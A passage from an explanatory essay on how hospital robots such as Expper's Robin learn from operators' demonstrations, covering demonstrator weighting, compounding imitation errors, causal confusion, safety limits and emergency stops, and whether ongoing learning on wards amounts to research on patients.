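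Staff also decide whom a robot meets. UMass Memorial Health's *Helping Children Heal, Robin the Robot Enhances Care for Pediatric Patients* describes how doctors, nurses and child life specialists choose which children get a visit from Robin, Expper's companion robot. They most often send it to children who have been in hospital for a while or are in isolation. Robin works only from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., partly so that children can sleep and spend time with their families. That seems like good care, but it means the robot never encounters children who are awake and crying at night.

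### Weighting, ranking and reviewing demonstrations

Researchers have several ways to learn from demonstrators of uneven quality. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists methods from 2019 onwards that give more reliable demonstrations more influence. In a simple version, each demonstrator k has a weight w_k, and training minimises

Σ_k w_k Σ_i L(π(s_i), a_i)

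where the inner sum covers that demonstrator's recordings. Suppose, in the cleaning example, that one group of careful operators supplied the 30% of recordings in which the robot stopped. If those recordings count three times as much as the others, stopping outweighs skipping by 0.9 to 0.7, and the robot learns to stop. Any weight above about 2.3 would be enough.

Somebody still has to find out who the careful operators are. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents a method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise without any labels for skill. It sorts the recorded samples into clusters, and a human then answers a few questions to establish which cluster is which. These questions would be essential on the ward in the example, because the larger cluster contains the samples that break the rule. The method's tests used a simulated walking robot and two, four, six or eight demonstrators,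 who each supplied 5,000 samples. When all the demonstrators were poor, the estimates of their expertise got worse as their number fell, although the learned behaviour held up. The gym instructor and the PhD student described earlier were each their robot's only teacher, so the method would have had no other teacher to compare them with.

A single weight per person also conflicts with the idea that expertise depends on what is being judged. A nurse who is scrupulous about cleaning may be brusque with patients, and giving that nurse a high weight would teach the robot both habits. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* makes the related criticism that most methods apply quality scores coarsely, for instance to a whole recording. It proposes finer scores within a hierarchy of behaviours. A hospital could similarly score entering, greeting and cleaning separately, with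 a different judge for each.

Some attempts to remove differences between demonstrators could also remove useful information. Tutor Intelligence, an industrial robotics company, adjusts demonstrations so that different operators' speeds match, according to MassRobotics' *Tutor Intelligence builds data factory to train robot AI* (2026). These differences may well be noise in a warehouse, but on a hospital ward one operator may be slower because the patients are frail.

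Ranking recordings is easier for people than demonstrating a task. T-REX, a 2019 method, uses recordings ranked from worst to best by people or by a known score, and learns a reward function that reproduces the ranking. Like the method in the pizza study, it assumes that people usually, but not always, favour the option with the higher reward. A robot that maximises the learned reward can in principle do better than anyone who demonstrated the task. Ranking would also let more patients contribute, because few could steer a robot but many could say which of two approaches to the bed felt better. Their rankings should affect how the robot approaches them, but not when it is cleaned.

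*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) tested T-REX and a new method, MinSubFI, on demonstrations of deliberately reduced quality. The researchers sorted the demonstrations by their true scores and, in the harshest case, kept only the worst 60%. On the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, both methods still outperformed the best demonstrations. On most other tasks, MinSubFI tended to do better as quality fell, though T-REX did exceptionally well on one. Demonstrations from real people were harder to learn from. In a simulated moon landing, competing imitation methods seemed unable to learn from them, and MinSubFI clearly did better, though only over three training runs. A visit to a patient's bedside also has no true score like the ones used in these tasks.

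An expert reviewer can catch a shared habit of breaking a rule, as long as the reviewer knows the rule. Rare breaches are easy to miss. If one visit in 100 contains a breach, a reviewer who watches 50 randomly chosen visits has about a 40% chance of seeing one, and needs to watch about 300 for a 95% chance.

Reviewers may also lack information that the demonstrator had. In an article summarised by ICT&health (2026), Xenia Kuiper points out that video does not record a patient's weight, a fragile hip or a slippery floor. She wants robot makers to combine video with sensor data and live demonstrations. She also wants care staff to correct robots' errors and decide which knowledge and values the robots receive.

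### What therapists who steer robots know

Remote operators seem like ideal teachers because the robot can carry out every command they send. In *Beyond the Session*, Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who had operated robots remotely in sessions with neurodivergent children, such as children with autism. Six were credentialed therapists, one was an educator, and two had no therapeutic credentials but had years of experience with the robots. They worked in places like homes and classrooms, so their experience may not carry over to a hospital ward. The researchers recruited them through someone who builds such robots, and only nine of the 22 people they approached took part, so the participants may like robots more than most therapists do.

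Most of the robot's operators knew far more about children than about robots. They made it speak by pressing buttons on a screen, and finding the right button took their attention away from the child. An occupational therapist made a button that had the robot say it was thinking, which filled the silence while she typed a reply. Another therapist had the robot say it was sleepy just before its battery ran out.

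Both were sensible ways to keep a session going, but they would make odd training data. A policy trained on them would learn to stall after a child's question even though it had nothing to type. It might also announce naps at random towards the end of a session, unless engineers gave it the battery level as an input.

Therapists also used information that a robot's sensors would not have. One said that a child who had been constipated for four days and was not sleeping might scratch someone when asked to identify an object. If a robot treated the scratch as a complaint about the exercise, it could drop a perfectly good one.

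All six therapists said that no single criterion shows which activities will suit a child. One explained that a ten-year-old with autism may be working on the same skills as a five-year-old. This suggests that age or diagnosis alone, which hospitals already have on file, may not be enough to adapt a robot to a patient.

Elbeleidy and colleagues distinguish documentation (writing down what happened) from evaluation (deciding whether it was good). They accept that software can help with documentation but want therapists to do all the evaluation. By that standard, a camera could record that a patient stepped back, but a person would have to decide whether to reward the robot for it. The researchers also want therapists to be able to override anything the robot does. They argue for better remote control rather than more autonomy, and did not study whether a robot could learn from the therapists'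 commands.

### Who teaches Robin?

Both child life specialists and company staff have operated Robin, which the hospitals and the company have described as a learning robot since 2020. That year, UCLA Health's *Welcome, Robin the AI robot* announced a year-long "training period" at its children's hospital. A child life specialist would provide Robin's voice and control its actions and expressions while it "learns" (UCLA's quotation marks) how to respond to families. The announcement also said Robin had an "associative memory" that would recognise emotions from children's faces and build dialogue by repeating patterns from earlier experiences.

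Child life specialists would be good teachers for a robot that comforts children, but the announcement did not specify whether or how their commands would become training data.

UCLA's researchers studied something else. From October 2020 to April 2021, in the middle of the planned training year, specialists made hour-long video visits to young patients through either Robin or an ordinary tablet. UCLA Health's *A visit from a social robot improves hospitalized children’s outlook* reports that 90% of parents whose children met Robin were "extremely likely" to ask for another visit, compared with 60% for the tablet. The researchers also asked about the children's feelings:

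| Change in the child's feelings | Robin | Tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, reported by children | up 29% | down 43% |
| Negative, reported by children | down 33% | down 33% |
| Positive, reported by parents | no change | up 16% |
| Negative, reported by parents | down 75% | no change |

Children and parents disagreed about how Robin compared with the tablet. The children reported that Robin raised their positive feelings more than the tablet did, but reduced their negative feelings no more. The parents reported that Robin was better only at reducing negative feelings, and that the tablet was better at raising positive ones. Engineers who rewarded positive feelings would therefore favour Robin if they used the children's answers, and the tablet if they used the parents'. The children presumably know better how they felt, though a frightened six-year-old may not be good at filling in a questionnaire.

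UCLA Health's summary does not give the number of children, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to chance. A person controlled Robin throughout, so the study compares a robot's body with a tablet and provides no evidence about learned behaviour. In 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *Expper Technologies Deploys 15 Therapeutic Robots Across Southern California Dental Clinics* quoted Expper's chief executive, Karen Khachikyan, as saying the company was still "in the process of publishing" a study from the hospital.

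By then other people were operating Robin. Expper Technologies' *Child Interaction Specialist* (2022), a job advertisement for a post in Yerevan, sought people to run the robots in medical settings. Most posts required near-native English, while a degree in psychology or child development was only an advantage and experience with children was preferable. These were minimum requirements, and the advertisement promised work alongside experts, so the people hired may have been better qualified. Rudin (2026), whose company sells an alternative, complains in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* that robotics companies are recruiting operators in lower-wage countries to produce training data.

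*Hospitals are leaning on an AI-powered therapy robot* (Golden, 2025) reported in September that Robin was in 30 healthcare facilities and about 30% autonomous. Remote operators did the rest while clinical staff watched. Khachikyan told Golden that the data from each interaction brought Robin closer to working independently, although UMass Memorial says nothing is recorded during visits. Less than a year later, Martirosyan, the co-founder, told Wessling that "in most situations, AI can handle everything", with operators in the background for the rest. Robin may have improved, or the two men may have been counting different things. Neither article explains what the 30% is a share of.

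In the published examples of Robin changing in response to people, humans decided what to change. Developers had it name a dog as its favourite animal, then a cat, then a chicken, and kept the chicken because it made children laugh. At UMass Memorial, the child life manager asked for Hanukkah songs and images, and the company added them. This is in a sense learning from reactions, but a person interpreted each reaction and could see that the change was harmless.

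Even staff who are present may not know whether they are reacting to the software of a robot like this or to its operator. The same manager watched Robin talk with a boy who communicated through words and pictures on a tablet. When he became frustrated, Robin told him not to rush. She called it "a beautiful example of the power of technology", but the hospital describes Robin as human-assisted, so an operator may have chosen those words. Using her praise as a training signal could therefore reward the software for something a person did.

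None of these accounts describes a training method. If Expper trains Robin on its operators' choices, the examples could come from UCLA's specialists, from staff in Yerevan who see the child through a camera, or from both. A hospital that wants to know whose judgement Robin learned from would have to ask which operators' sessions were used in training and who checked them.

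## Errors in unfamiliar situations and the fixed limits that contain them

A robot that copies human demonstrations can fail even if the best nurse in the hospital supplied all of them. Behaviour cloning teaches the robot what to do in the situations the nurse encountered. A skilled nurse rarely gets into bad situations, so her recordings contain few examples of recovering from them.

Suppose a nurse steers a robot down the middle of a corridor a hundred times. The trained robot copies her almost perfectly but drifts ten centimetres to the left. It is now closer to the wall than she ever steered it, and its training data contain little about what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it closer still. A difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use is called distribution shift, and in this case the robot itself caused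 it.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a task, and let ε be the probability that the robot chooses differently from its teacher, averaged over the situations the teacher met. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a mistaken step and 0 for a correct one. If J(π) is the robot's expected total cost and J(π*) is the teacher's, then

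J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001, 100 decisions per run and a teacher who makes no mistakes, the robot takes at most 10 mistaken steps per run on average. If errors did not compound, this limit would be 0.1, the number of decisions (T) times the error rate (ε).

A robot that agrees with its teacher 99.9% of the time can still average ten errors in a run of 100 decisions. At an error rate of 0.001, it would average 0.1 errors per run if earlier errors didn't cause later ones. If those errors all fall on the first decision, the robot gets that decision wrong in one run out of ten. If it can't recover, it gets all 100 decisions wrong in that run, so the average across runs is 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the run and the robot still can't recover, the average is about 4.9.

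Many tasks stay far below the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the outcome depends on how easily the teacher could repair a mistake. If u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, the robot's extra cost is at most uTε, as long as ε counts mistakes in the situations the robot itself gets into. A teacher could correct a ten-centimetre drift in a few steps, so u might be 3 and the limit on the extra cost 0.3. Nobody can undo a collision that has pulled out a patient's drip, so in that case u may be as large as the number of steps left in the task.

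The T² bound guarantees nothing for long tasks. With the same error rate and 1,000 decisions, it allows a mistake at every step. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 decisions in under two minutes.

### Correction by a teacher during practice

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations the robot actually reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. The robot acts on that policy while the teacher states what she would have done in each situation it reaches. Engineers add these answers to the old data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. If the robot tends to drift towards the wall, for example, the data soon include what to do there.

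Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods. In theory, with DAgger the robot's mistakes grow in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, instead of T². That holds if the teacher could recover from the robot's mistakes and if the software can represent a policy that matches her in all the situations collected.

On a ward, unlike in a video game, the robot would have to make mistakes near people it could hurt so that the teacher could correct it, and the first rounds would be the worst. A hospital could hold those rounds in an empty ward, with staff acting as patients. SPARC, the method used in the gym and the school, avoids some of the danger by letting the teacher block bad actions, but the robot then presumably learns less about recovering from them.

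The teacher's part is also harder than it sounds, because she has to say what she would do at a given instant without actually steering. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a study of a robot that drives among pedestrians, points out that driving is fluid and hard to label moment by moment.

Another weakness of DAgger is that it treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near a cliff, where going straight over the edge may make the expert easy to imitate. Similarly, a robot bringing water to a patient might get stuck behind a bed as soon as it enters the room. The teacher's only sensible command would then be "wait", and the robot could score very well by predicting that command for the rest of the visit without delivering the water. The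 paper's solution is to train on how bad the consequences of each action would be over the rest of the task, but someone then has to put numbers on those consequences, including the patient's thirst.

### Choosing from a list and setting a speed

Newer theoretical results are more encouraging than earlier ones in some cases and less encouraging in others, depending largely on whether the robot picks an action from a list, such as knock, wait or enter, or sets a quantity such as its speed.

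For lists, the old bound may be too gloomy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues about a way of scoring the policy during training called log loss. For each demonstration, the policy pays a penalty of

−log(probability it gave to the teacher's action)

The penalty is about 0.1 if the policy gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, but 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes count heavily. With this score, a longer task may not worsen the robot's performance, at least in some settings.

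When a robot learns speeds and steering angles, it is always slightly off, because a learned speed is never exactly the teacher's. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a discouraging result about these errors. In some tasks, a policy's errors in use exceed its errors in training by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves and the teacher's actions change smoothly from one situation to the next, which should make them easy to copy. The result applies to any policy that is also smooth, always acts the same way in the same situation and learns only from demonstrations. If an error of one millimetre grew by 5% at each step, for example, it would reach 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

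Good demonstrations don't show how the robot would respond to corrections the teacher never had to make. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations, and a policy that imitates the teacher well will destabilise one of them. For instance, a robot with a full tray might swing wide when it turns sharply, but recordings of gentle driving would never show this.

In a deliberately difficult simulation of one such system, plain behaviour cloning drifted far off course. Diffusion policies, which draw an action from a learned range of possibilities instead of always giving the same one, did better. Action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions at a time, improved the results further. However, sending no commands or random ones beat every learned policy, because this system, unlike those in most real tasks, settled down when left alone.

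More usefully for hospitals, Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning keeps errors small if the demonstrations are varied enough and the teacher's actions steady the robot. With no patient in the room, an operator could start some demonstrations with the robot too close to a wall or at an awkward angle to a bed, then show it how to recover.

### Stopping for the wrong reason

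A robot can also copy the right action while relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving well, but on the road the light won't come on until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake. A model trained on images without the light would have had to rely on the road ahead, and would have driven better.

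Something similar could happen on a ward. When an alarm sounds, the staff in the corridor stop, and the operator stops the robot. Suppose the recordings contain 20 alarms, all with staff in view. "Stop when an alarm sounds" and "stop when the staff stop" both predict the operator's action every time, so nothing in the data favours the right rule. If the robot learns the second rule, it will ignore an alarm at three in the morning because the corridor is empty, and carry on towards the room that a team is about to run to.

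The robot's own last action can be an even more misleading cue. If an operator changes the command once in every 100 decisions, the rule "repeat the last command" predicts the operator's choice correctly 99% of the time, but a stationary robot that had learned only this rule would never start moving.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the diagnosis. It treats the problem as distribution shift, which engineers can measure and correct for directly, and argues that talk of causes mostly confuses matters. The one exception it accepts is a cause missing from the data altogether, which will make the robot do badly even with unlimited demonstrations. A robot without a microphone has this problem because the alarm prompts both the staff and the operator to act, but the recordings capture only the staff's reaction and not the alarm itself.

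Both accounts leave a hospital with much the same work. Engineers need examples that separate the cues, such as an alarm in an empty corridor, or staff who stop to chat while the operator drives on. Staff often stop to chat, but someone would probably have to stage the alarm in an empty corridor.

### Emergencies that nobody recorded

*From Learning to Relearning* (2021), a paper on bias in robot navigation, points out that hospital robots will meet emergencies in which doctors and care staff rush through the hallways. Ordinary recordings contain almost none of this. If a ward has one resuscitation a month, a hundred hours of recording have about a 13% chance of including one. A 20-minute resuscitation would make up only 0.3% of those hours, so a policy could get all of it wrong and still match the operator 99.7% of the time. The operator might also have parked the robot and gone to help,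 in which case the recording wouldn't show how to drive the robot during an emergency.

Taylor and colleagues at the University of California San Diego developed SafeDQN, a system that helps a robot find its way round an emergency department without interrupting treatment. They used documentaries and reality shows such as "Trauma: Life in the ER" to develop it, according to *New Navigation System to Guide Robots in Emergency Rooms*. Taylor's thesis, *Human-Robot Teaming in Safety-Critical Environments*, describes SafeDQN as reinforcement learning that takes account of acuity, meaning how urgently a patient needs care. The robot estimates acuity from how many staff are around a patient and how fast they move, and it avoids the busiest groups. UC San Diego reported that SafeDQN found safer and more efficient paths than the other systems in every case in simulation, and that a test on a physical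 robot was still to come.

Television footage makes up for the shortage of examples because producers seek out emergencies, but they presumably prefer ones in which staff move quickly. This system would classify a patient who is quietly getting worse, with one nurse standing still beside the bed, as low-acuity. A robot should keep away when many staff are moving fast, but it should not enter just because the staff are still.

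People in a hurry also behave differently towards the robot. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, simulated a robot among 20 pedestrians and varied how likely people were to respond to it when they could see it. Their policy, trained by reinforcement learning, collided in 1% of runs when the average probability was 0.7, and in 6% when it was 0.3. Over the same range, collisions with ORCA, a rule-based method, rose from 3% to 22%. ORCA assumes that everyone will do their share of the avoiding, but a doctor running to a cardiac arrest won't, and a patient with poor sight may not be able to. Training with crowds that became less and less responsive probably helped Shen and colleagues' policy.

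### Eleven hours on a campus

Han and colleagues show how much behaviour cloning can improve without new data. They drove a small wheeled robot around a university campus for 11 hours over two weeks, often between classes, when 5 to 30 people were nearby. Ordinary software kept the robot on a set path, and an operator took over when people were in the way. The robot was following the path in 73% of the recorded decisions, so a policy that ignored people could still have scored quite well in training.

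The Ratatouille recipe changes how the software learns from these recordings. It adds a mirror image of each one, so an example of passing someone on the left also provides an example of passing on the right. It has the software predict three actions at a time. It also limits the part of the network that represents the path, so the software relies more on where people are. Every 50,000 training steps, it moves the network's weights 30% of the way towards random values, which seems to keep the network able to learn.

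In simulation, the success rate rose from 28% with plain behaviour cloning to 98%. The researchers then ran each system 24 times with a real robot and four to six people:

| System | Successful runs | Collisions per metre | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 38% | 0.06 | 23.3 seconds |
| Ratatouille | 79% | 0.01 | 28.2 seconds |
| Earlier behaviour-cloning system | 25% | 0.08 | 37.5 seconds |

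According to the paper's summary, Ratatouille cut collisions sixfold and tripled success, but success tripled only in simulation and roughly doubled with real people. Plain behaviour cloning was the fastest, largely because the robot often drove straight into people. When this happened, the researchers paused the run until the person had moved out of the way.

Ratatouille still had one collision per 100 metres. At that rate, a delivery robot that drove five kilometres a day in similar conditions would hit somebody about 50 times a day. The rate in hospitals would probably be lower because their corridors are usually emptier than the test paths, but 24 runs are too few to estimate it precisely. Han and colleagues say that the remaining collisions were milder, often a slight clip during a turn. A clip that a student can ignore might still cause a patient who had a hip operation last week to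 fall.

Some results don't fit the theory neatly. Predicting several actions at a time helped only a little, and policies that set speeds as continuous numbers did better than those that chose from a list of 25, which surprised the researchers. The largest gains came from the mirrored data, the shifts towards random weights and the choice of training algorithm. Many of plain behaviour cloning's errors here may have come from poor training. Better methods can reduce these errors, though perhaps not enough for use on a ward.

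Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, addressed compounding error differently, with a policy that learns whole paths instead of one step at a time. It predicts how the crowd will move as well as where the robot should go. They trained it on an operator's 160 demonstrations in a simulated warehouse. It reached its goal in 98% of runs and averaged 0.03 collisions per run, compared with 88% and 0.12 for behaviour cloning. But behaviour cloning also got down to 0.03 when it received the same description of the crowd as their policy. The better description seems to account for the drop in collisions, while learning whole paths mainly helped the robot keep its distance from people.

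The gap was much wider on real recordings from SCAND, the collection that HUMAIN also learned from. Behaviour cloning averaged 0.95 collisions per five-second clip, and the new method averaged 0.04. However, the pedestrians were replayed recordings, so they couldn't react to the robot. The researchers also left out places with walls or furniture in the way, though a hospital ward is full of beds, chairs and drip stands.

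Most robots that work among people today probably depend less on learning than these papers might suggest. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of steering a real robot around volunteers, in 320 runs, and none was a learned policy. They had meant to include reinforcement learning, but most of the policies they considered performed badly outside simulation. One popular policy could decide only every two seconds on the robot's computer. At the test's top speed of 0.6 metres per second, the robot would have travelled 1.2 metres between decisions.

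### Distance, speed and an independent stop

The main reply to these objections is that a learned policy doesn't have to be perfect if engineers place it inside fixed safety limits that it can't override and that prevent its worst mistakes. Kartal and colleagues don't guarantee that their policy will avoid collisions. They plan to leave that job to lower-level controllers and use the policy for socially appropriate behavior.

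The most basic limit is a minimum distance from people. It has to be long enough for the robot to stop before a person who is walking towards it arrives. If the person moves at speed v_p and the robot at v_r, a simple version is

D = v_p(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + v_r t_b / 2 + m

Here t_r is the time the robot takes to react, t_b is the time it takes to brake, and m is a margin for sensor error. Suppose the robot drives at 0.6 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes in 0.6 seconds, with a margin of 10 centimetres. Then D is 1.68 metres for someone who walks at 1.6 metres per second and 3.6 metres for a nurse who runs at 4 metres per second.

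In a narrow corridor, a robot that kept these distances would stop for almost everyone. A speed cap makes the limit more practical. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot brakes in half the time, and the distance it must keep from a walking person drops to about one metre. A slower robot also does less damage if the calculation is wrong, because halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. However, deliveries take longer, and the robot spends more time in people's way.

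Software can freeze, so the robot also needs a stop that doesn't depend on the computer running the policy. A bumper or a separate scanner can cut power to the wheels directly, and staff can press a stop button. A robot that balances on two wheels may fall over if it suddenly loses power, so engineers have to design the stop for the particular robot.

Two separate protections can make an accident very unlikely. If the policy makes a dangerous move once in 1,000 decisions, and the stop misses one dangerous move in 1,000, a dangerous move gets through once in a million decisions. This assumes that the two fail independently. If both rely on the same scanner, they will miss the same things. The scanner on the robot in RESONATE measured in a flat plane 35 centimetres above the floor. A scanner like that can detect a patient's shins but not a drip line hanging above that plane.

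### Filters and handing over to a person

A run-time filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any action outside the limits with the nearest one they allow. This corrects a robot that is only slightly too close more gently than an emergency stop would.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a patient, and let h be its distance from the patient minus 0.5. The filter could require that

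h_next ≥ 0.8h

so that each step uses up at most a fifth of the remaining room. At 1.5 metres from the patient, h is 1 and the robot may come 20 centimetres closer. If the policy proposes 30, the filter reduces it to 20. The next step can be at most 16 centimetres, and the steps keep shrinking, so the robot never reaches the half-metre line if the patient stays still. If the patient leans forward, the filter needs a good prediction of that movement, or the robot will already be too close.

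Filters can also create unfamiliar situations. No filter changed the operator's commands during the demonstrations, so the recordings don't show what to do when a filter cuts a 30-centimetre movement to 20. The policy may keep commanding movements beyond the limit, leaving the robot stuck beside the bed. Engineers can reduce this problem by leaving the filter on during demonstrations.

In situations that neither the policy nor the filter handles well, the robot can stop and ask a person to take over, but it first has to recognize such a situation. A common method is to train several policies on different samples of the data and have the robot call for help when their outputs differ. In the corridor drift, the outputs would probably differ near the wall, where each policy has little data. But if staff stopped at every alarm in the recordings, all the policies may have learned to respond to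 the staff stopping instead of to the alarm. In the empty corridor, they would then all choose the same wrong action, and the robot would not call for help.

Even a good detector creates extra work for staff. Suppose a robot visits 200 rooms a day and two of the visits are unfamiliar. If the detector catches 90% of those and also flags 5% of ordinary visits, staff get about 12 calls a day, of which only about 15% are necessary. With so many false alarms, staff may start to approve whatever the robot was going to do. The detector would still miss an unfamiliar visit about once every five days.

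Handing control to a remote operator also takes time. If the operator needs 15 seconds to understand the scene, a robot moving at 0.6 metres per second would travel nine metres in that time. The robot therefore has to wait, possibly blocking a doorway.

### Harms that distance does not measure

All these limits depend on the robot recognising danger from distances and speeds. This works for collisions, but a robot that has stopped a metre from the bed and speaks quietly can still do serious harm.

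Suppose a patient tells the robot that her chest feels tight but it's probably nothing, and the robot replies that she is doing well and should try to rest, so she decides not to press the call button. The robot may have learned that sentence from an excellent nurse, who said it to many patients after reading their charts and taking their pulse. If the recordings contain the nurse's words but not her checks, the data lack her reason for reassuring them, and more recordings of the same kind won't supply it.

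A fixed limit can help here too, but it has to restrict what the robot says and does rather than where it goes. The hospital could forbid the robot to comment on whether a symptom is serious, and have it call a nurse whenever a patient mentions pain or trouble breathing. This would produce many unnecessary calls and miss patients whose speech the software can't understand, as may happen with ALS. Some patients might still feel reassured because the robot came and listened, so it should tell them that it can't judge symptoms.

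The robot's usual safe response, stopping, can cause a worse problem during a resuscitation. Suppose a robot is halfway through a door when a team arrives with a trolley. There are people close by on both sides, so the distance limit keeps the robot from moving, and it blocks the team. The robot has still complied with the limit, because it has stayed still and hit no one.

The hospital can write rules for emergencies in advance. The robot could receive the alarm directly from the hospital's call system, so that it doesn't have to infer an emergency from what the staff are doing. A rule could forbid it to wait in doorways. When the alarm sounds, it could move to the nearest parking place or, if people are already too close, release its brakes so that somebody can push it aside. Pushing is probably quicker, since a robot moving at a cautious 0.2 metres per second needs seven and a half seconds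 to travel 1.5 metres. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority when "keep still near people" conflicts with "clear the door", and staff need to practise with the robot in drills.

None of these rules applies before someone has raised the alarm. The robot may be the first to enter the room of a patient who has collapsed. A learned policy could easily mistake the patient's silence for sleep, because silent patients in the recordings were nearly always asleep. The robot therefore needs another written rule, to call a nurse if it expects an answer and doesn't get one.

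## When learning on the ward becomes an experiment on patients

Even with all these rules in place, a hospital would still have to decide whether the robot should keep learning once it works with patients. Engineers have three options.

A robot can use a policy that was trained off the ward and then frozen, so that nothing a patient does changes the policy.

They can also freeze the policy between updates, record the robot's visits, and retrain the policy on the recordings every few months. Patients supply the training data, and staff have to get used to a slightly different robot after each update.

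With online learning, the robot's policy changes from one encounter to the next. If the patient in bed 12 turns away when the robot speaks loudly, the robot may speak more quietly to the patient in bed 13.

Retraining a robot at intervals can put patients in much the same position as online learning does, except that any improvement comes later. If the robot always knocks, its recordings can't show how patients would have reacted if it had called out instead, so engineers may have it vary its behaviour at random between updates.

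### Some patients get the worse option

A robot can't find out which of two actions is better without trying both, a process called exploration. Suppose a robot reminds patients who have just had hip surgery to wait for a nurse before getting up. One wording persuades 70% of them to wait and another persuades 50%, but nobody knows this yet.

The first few patients lose nothing on average, because either wording might be the better one. Suppose 20 patients have now heard each wording, and 14 of the first group and 10 of the second have waited. The robot now has some reason to prefer the first wording. If it gives patient 41 the second one to make sure, it lowers that patient's chance of waiting by 20 percentage points, going by the results so far, and only later patients benefit from what it learns.

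The total cost of exploration is

Σ_t (μ_best − μ_t)

where μ_best is the success rate of the best action and μ_t is the success rate of the action that patient t received. A conventional trial would need about 93 patients per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The 93 who hear the second wording add 0.2 each, so about 19 more people get up alone than if everyone had heard the first.

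The ward as a whole gains more than it loses, since 20 more of every hundred later patients will wait for help, but the 19 do not benefit. Thompson sampling, the method used in the mall, would usually reduce their number by favouring the first wording as evidence builds up. Epsilon-greedy never stops exploring, so with ε at 0.05, 2.5% of patients would hear the worse wording for as long as the robot was in use.

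Experimenting did very little harm in the mall. When Song and colleagues rewarded the robot for a proper goodbye, it spent 17 of 480 encounters on two speaking styles that never achieved one. The best style, at its usual success rate, would have produced about seven goodbyes in those 17 encounters. The researchers had also tried all six styles beforehand and agreed they were safe. A hospital can likewise limit exploration to harmless options, but the robot then learns only about choices that matter little.

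### The argument that this is research

Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, argue that a medical system which goes on learning from its patients is doing research on them. They have diagnostic software in mind more than robots. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Training a medical system on patients' data in the first place is research.
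2. A system that keeps learning in use is going through the same process.
3. Today's patient would do just as well with a copy that had stopped learning, so the learning is for other people's benefit.
4. Activities with that purpose need ethical review and, as a rule, the patient's consent.

The last two premises rely on the Belmont Report, a 1978 statement of research ethics by a US national commission. It defines clinical practice as interventions designed solely to improve an individual patient's well-being, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge, meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people studied. Its general rule is that an activity with any element of research should undergo review.

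The first premise comes from an earlier framework by McCradden and colleagues, and someone who rejects it can reject the second as well. The third doesn't depend on either, and it is stronger for an exploring robot than for diagnostic software. A program that learns in the background treats today's patient as well as a copy that had stopped learning would, whereas a robot that tries two wordings of a reminder treats some patients worse. The robot's hypothesis is also easy to identify. Sparrow and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what a neural network is testing as it adjusts itself, but the robot is plainly testing which reminder works better.

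The risk from updates is another reason for review. An update can overwrite things the robot had already learned, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Even an improvement can cause accidents, because a nurse may still believe that the robot always stops at the door after an update has changed that.

Sparrow and colleagues also worry that a manufacturer whose product improves with every patient has a reason to encourage unnecessary use, especially by people with rare conditions, whose data are scarce. A robot company short of recordings from isolation rooms would have a reason to recommend visits there.

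They make an exception for learning that serves only the patient it comes from. A companion robot that learned which song calms one woman in the evenings would be providing care. If the company used what the robot learned from her to improve it for other people, the exception would no longer apply.

### The reply that it is quality improvement

Hospitals routinely change how they work without asking patients for written consent. A nurse in charge who suspects that patients sleep better after an earlier drinks round can move the round and see whether they do. This is quality improvement, which Sparrow and colleagues, quoting earlier work, define as systematic, data-guided activity designed to bring "immediate, positive changes" to care in particular settings. Many hospitals don't require research review for such projects.

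A robot that learns how to greet people on one ward looks like a similar case. Asking patients to sign a consent form for each greeting would bother them more than a poor greeting would. Faden and colleagues, whom Sparrow's team also discuss, want oversight to depend on an activity's risks and benefits, whether or not it counts as research. On that view, a robot learning to greet people needs little oversight, but one learning to give reminders after hip surgery needs a good deal.

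Sparrow and colleagues accept that the quality-improvement label is more plausible when a system learns from one site's patients in order to improve care at that site, but they still resist using it broadly. They don't mention exploration, which gives them another reason to resist. The nurse moves the drinks round because she expects the change to help everyone on it, whereas a robot that tries a wording it already predicts will be worse is not making an immediate, positive change for the patient who hears it.

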